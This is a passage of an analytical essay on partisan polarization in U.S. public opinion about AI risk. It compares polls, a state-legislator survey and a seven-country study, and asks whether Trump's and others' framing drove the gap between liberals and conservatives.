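Republicans in the AP-NORC poll were more likely than Democrats to rank economic growth and competition with countries like China as highly important, while Democrats gave more weight to the environment. Respondents to Politico's poll were split on whether it was acceptable to slow AI development and perhaps fall behind other countries, even though most thought AI might destroy humanity. Trump voters were especially likely to want to keep the lead.

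This seems to conflict with a Fox News poll from December 2025, in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Majorities of every group, including Republicans, chose careful development. But Fox presented staying ahead as a reason to move quickly, whereas Politico asked people to accept that the United States might fall behind. Many voters would choose caution on Fox's question but hesitate on Politico's, because people tend to dislike losing a lead more than they value extending one.

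Marc Andreessen said in 2023 that his conversations in Washington changed once someone mentioned China, and many voters also seem to respond differently when China comes up. The argument about China divides people who share the same fear of AI more clearly than any other argument opponents make. It is also an argument about policy, so someone can fully believe Coxon's warning and still worry about what China would do during an American slowdown.

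The parties are most divided over Trump himself. In *Trump and AI*, 86% of Democrats disapproved of his handling of AI policy and 4% approved. Republicans approved by 40% to 18%, but 42% weren't sure, even a day or two after six posts about the AI "hoax". Almost no Republicans were unsure about his performance as president, with 77% approving and 23% disapproving.

Polls differ on Trump's overall rating on AI mainly because some make it easier to decline to answer. In *Trump and AI*, 19% approved, 52% disapproved and 29% chose "not sure". In the AP-NORC poll, where almost everyone gave an opinion, 31% approved and 67% disapproved. A newspaper could accurately report that half the country disapproves or that two-thirds does, depending on which poll it used.

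### Neither party owns the issue

Voters have no settled view of which party to trust on AI, so they haven't sorted the issue into the usual party dispute. The Washington Times (2026) reported an NBC News poll from early March 2026 in which 20% thought Republicans would handle AI better and 19% chose Democrats. Fox News (2026) found Democrats ahead by 51% to 46% in April. The New York Times and Siena found Republicans ahead by two points in September, AP-NORC found Democrats ahead by two later that month, and Navigator gave Democrats a nine-point lead in October.

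Much of this variation comes from the answers each poll offered. Almost everyone in the Fox poll picked a party, but 39% of AP-NORC's respondents trusted neither. In Navigator's poll, 44% trusted neither party on AI or didn't know, compared with 20% on immigration and 26% on jobs and the economy. Only about half of people who identify with a party told AP-NORC that their own party would do better on AI.

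Age and sex divided voters more than the national totals suggest. Rothschild reports that Republicans led on AI by 15 points among people aged 45 to 64 and trailed by 32 points among those under 30. They led by 14 points among men and trailed by 6 among women.

One reason for the uncertainty is that most people vote on other issues. Only 6% of the voters in The Argument's survey ranked AI among their two most important issues. They also know little about the people in the dispute. In October, after a year of attacks on Dario Amodei by David Sacks and several weeks of attacks by the president, 83% of Americans told Navigator they were unfamiliar with him. The attacks may have influenced legislators, investors and journalists, but they can't have changed many voters' opinions of Amodei.

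Voters' distrust of the industry is much more widespread. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In Demand Progress's poll, 70% of likely voters, and 58% of Republicans, distrusted the companies to make safety a high enough priority. This distrust helps both sides of the debate, because people who distrust AI companies may believe either that the companies are building something dangerous or that they are inventing a danger to win favourable rules.

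### State legislators and four triggers

Voters can agree that AI needs managing without saying how, but legislators have to write the rules, and the parties often divide over them. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, and received answers from 129 offices in 44 states.

Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers to general questions. Overall, 65% of respondents wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. When asked to choose, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, rather than easy to set aside given the benefits for innovation. But 67% of Democrats favoured formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most other Republicans preferred looser oversight,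 and 8% would have left it to the industry.

Only about 2% of the legislators replied, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to do so. The sample also somewhat overrepresented Republicans. The survey still gives a picture of the parties' views before anyone had told them what to think about AI.

Jacobson and colleagues also studied four state laws, and identified four things that can turn a new subject into a party dispute.

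The first is **how the problem is defined**. In 2019 Idaho considered a bill on software that courts use to assess defendants before trial. When supporters talked about racial bias, opponents denied that the software was biased. The bill's Republican sponsor then emphasised transparency, dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias, and won support from both parties.

The second is the **policy tool**. Illinois legislators from both parties agreed in 2019 that employers should tell job applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews. Two years later, a group of Republicans voted against an amendment that required some employers to report applicants' race.

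The third is **who takes part**. When Colorado debated a bill on the use of AI in insurance in 2021, ten insurance associations testified against it or asked for big changes, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics appeared. The vote followed party lines. A year later, six academics supported a bill to limit facial recognition, and it won more Republican votes. The bills differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the academics' support won the extra votes.

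The last is the existing policy area to which legislators attach the new subject. A bill about AI can become a bill about policing, consumer protection or civil rights, and the parties' existing positions on that subject then carry over to it. Jacobson and colleagues call the search for a more favorable area "subsystem shopping".

None of these laws dealt with catastrophe, but the triggers fit the dispute over AI risk well. Trump redefined the problem when he added AI risk to his list of hoaxes. Sacks drew attention to who was taking part when he attacked the advocates' donors. Sacks and Andreessen both present AI rules as part of the contest with China, where Republicans already want to move fast.

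The choice of policy tool can divide the parties even without ridicule. As originally written, SB 1047 would have created a new state agency, and many Republicans dislike new agencies whatever they regulate. Advocates were therefore likely to lose some conservatives as they moved from general warnings to proposals for licences, audits and fines.

### Citizens and elites in seven countries

Evidence from abroad suggests that a left-right division over AI safety is not inevitable. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They showed each person pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, which varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules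 would be national or international.

Because the features varied at random, the researchers could measure how much each one affected people's choices. People chose a proposal that put safety first about 56% of the time and one that put innovation first about 44% of the time. This 12-point difference was roughly four times as large as the effect of either of the other two features. The preference for safety appeared in every country, though in China it was small enough that it could be due to chance. Americans preferred government authority to self-regulation by companies, but had no clear preference between national and international rules.

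People on the left and right did not differ in which kinds of regulation they preferred. Their preferences depended more on how risky and unpredictable they thought AI was, and how much they expected it to affect them. But Americans made up only a seventh of the sample, so averaging across countries could have hidden a division in the United States. The survey of Germans and Americans about moderating AI output did find party differences.

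Lundgren and Tallberg also compared ordinary citizens with an elite of people with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs. The elite preferred safety to innovation less strongly than others did, but were more inclined to put governments in charge instead of companies. This puts them closer to the investors on the first question and to the investors' critics on the second. But the elite in this survey are lawyers and managers, not venture capitalists or senators, so the results don't show what people with real influence over AI policy want.

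### Did the opponents' framing cause the gap?

Trump's "hoax" posts did not create the gap between liberals and conservatives, because he wrote them on 14 September and YouGov had published its figures by the next day. The posts could have widened the gap afterwards.

The share of conservatives worried about AI barely changed between 2023 and 2026, going from 45% to 44%. The mockery of doomers began in 2022, early enough that it might have affected these results, but if it had convinced conservatives that the danger was silly, the share should have fallen.

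The opponents may still have affected conservative opinion, because conservatives might otherwise have become more worried. If AI's progress would have raised their concern by 19 points, as it did among liberals, and ridicule and party loyalty cancelled that rise, then the framing had a large effect. If their concern would have stayed at 44% anyway, the framing had no effect. YouGov would have recorded the same numbers in both cases, and no one surveyed a group of conservatives who had never heard the attacks.

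Another explanation is the change of president. Joe Biden was responsible for AI policy in 2023, but by 2025 Trump was, and he promoted the industry and appeared with its executives. That gives liberals who distrust him reason to worry more about AI, and conservatives reason to worry less. If so, party loyalty matters a great deal, but jokes about doomers may not. Trump's attacks could even have increased liberals' concern, since when he calls something a hoax, some of them probably take that as a sign that it is real.

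People also change what they call themselves. If some worried moderates began to describe themselves as liberals between 2023 and 2026, the figure for liberals would rise without anyone becoming more worried. Annenberg's repeated interviews avoid this problem, but they ended in July.

The effects of September's events are even harder to separate. Coxon's warning and Trump's posts came only six days apart, so many people probably heard about both at about the same time. If the warning made 10% of Republicans worry and the posts reassured another 10%, a poll would show no change.

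Researchers could separate the two with an experiment that gives some Republicans Coxon's warning alone, others the warning with Trump's reply, and a third group neither, then asks them all how worried they are. It would work best with people who missed the original news, and there may be many of them. In the week after Trump renamed AI "Super Intelligence", 59% of Americans told Navigator they had heard little or nothing about the change.
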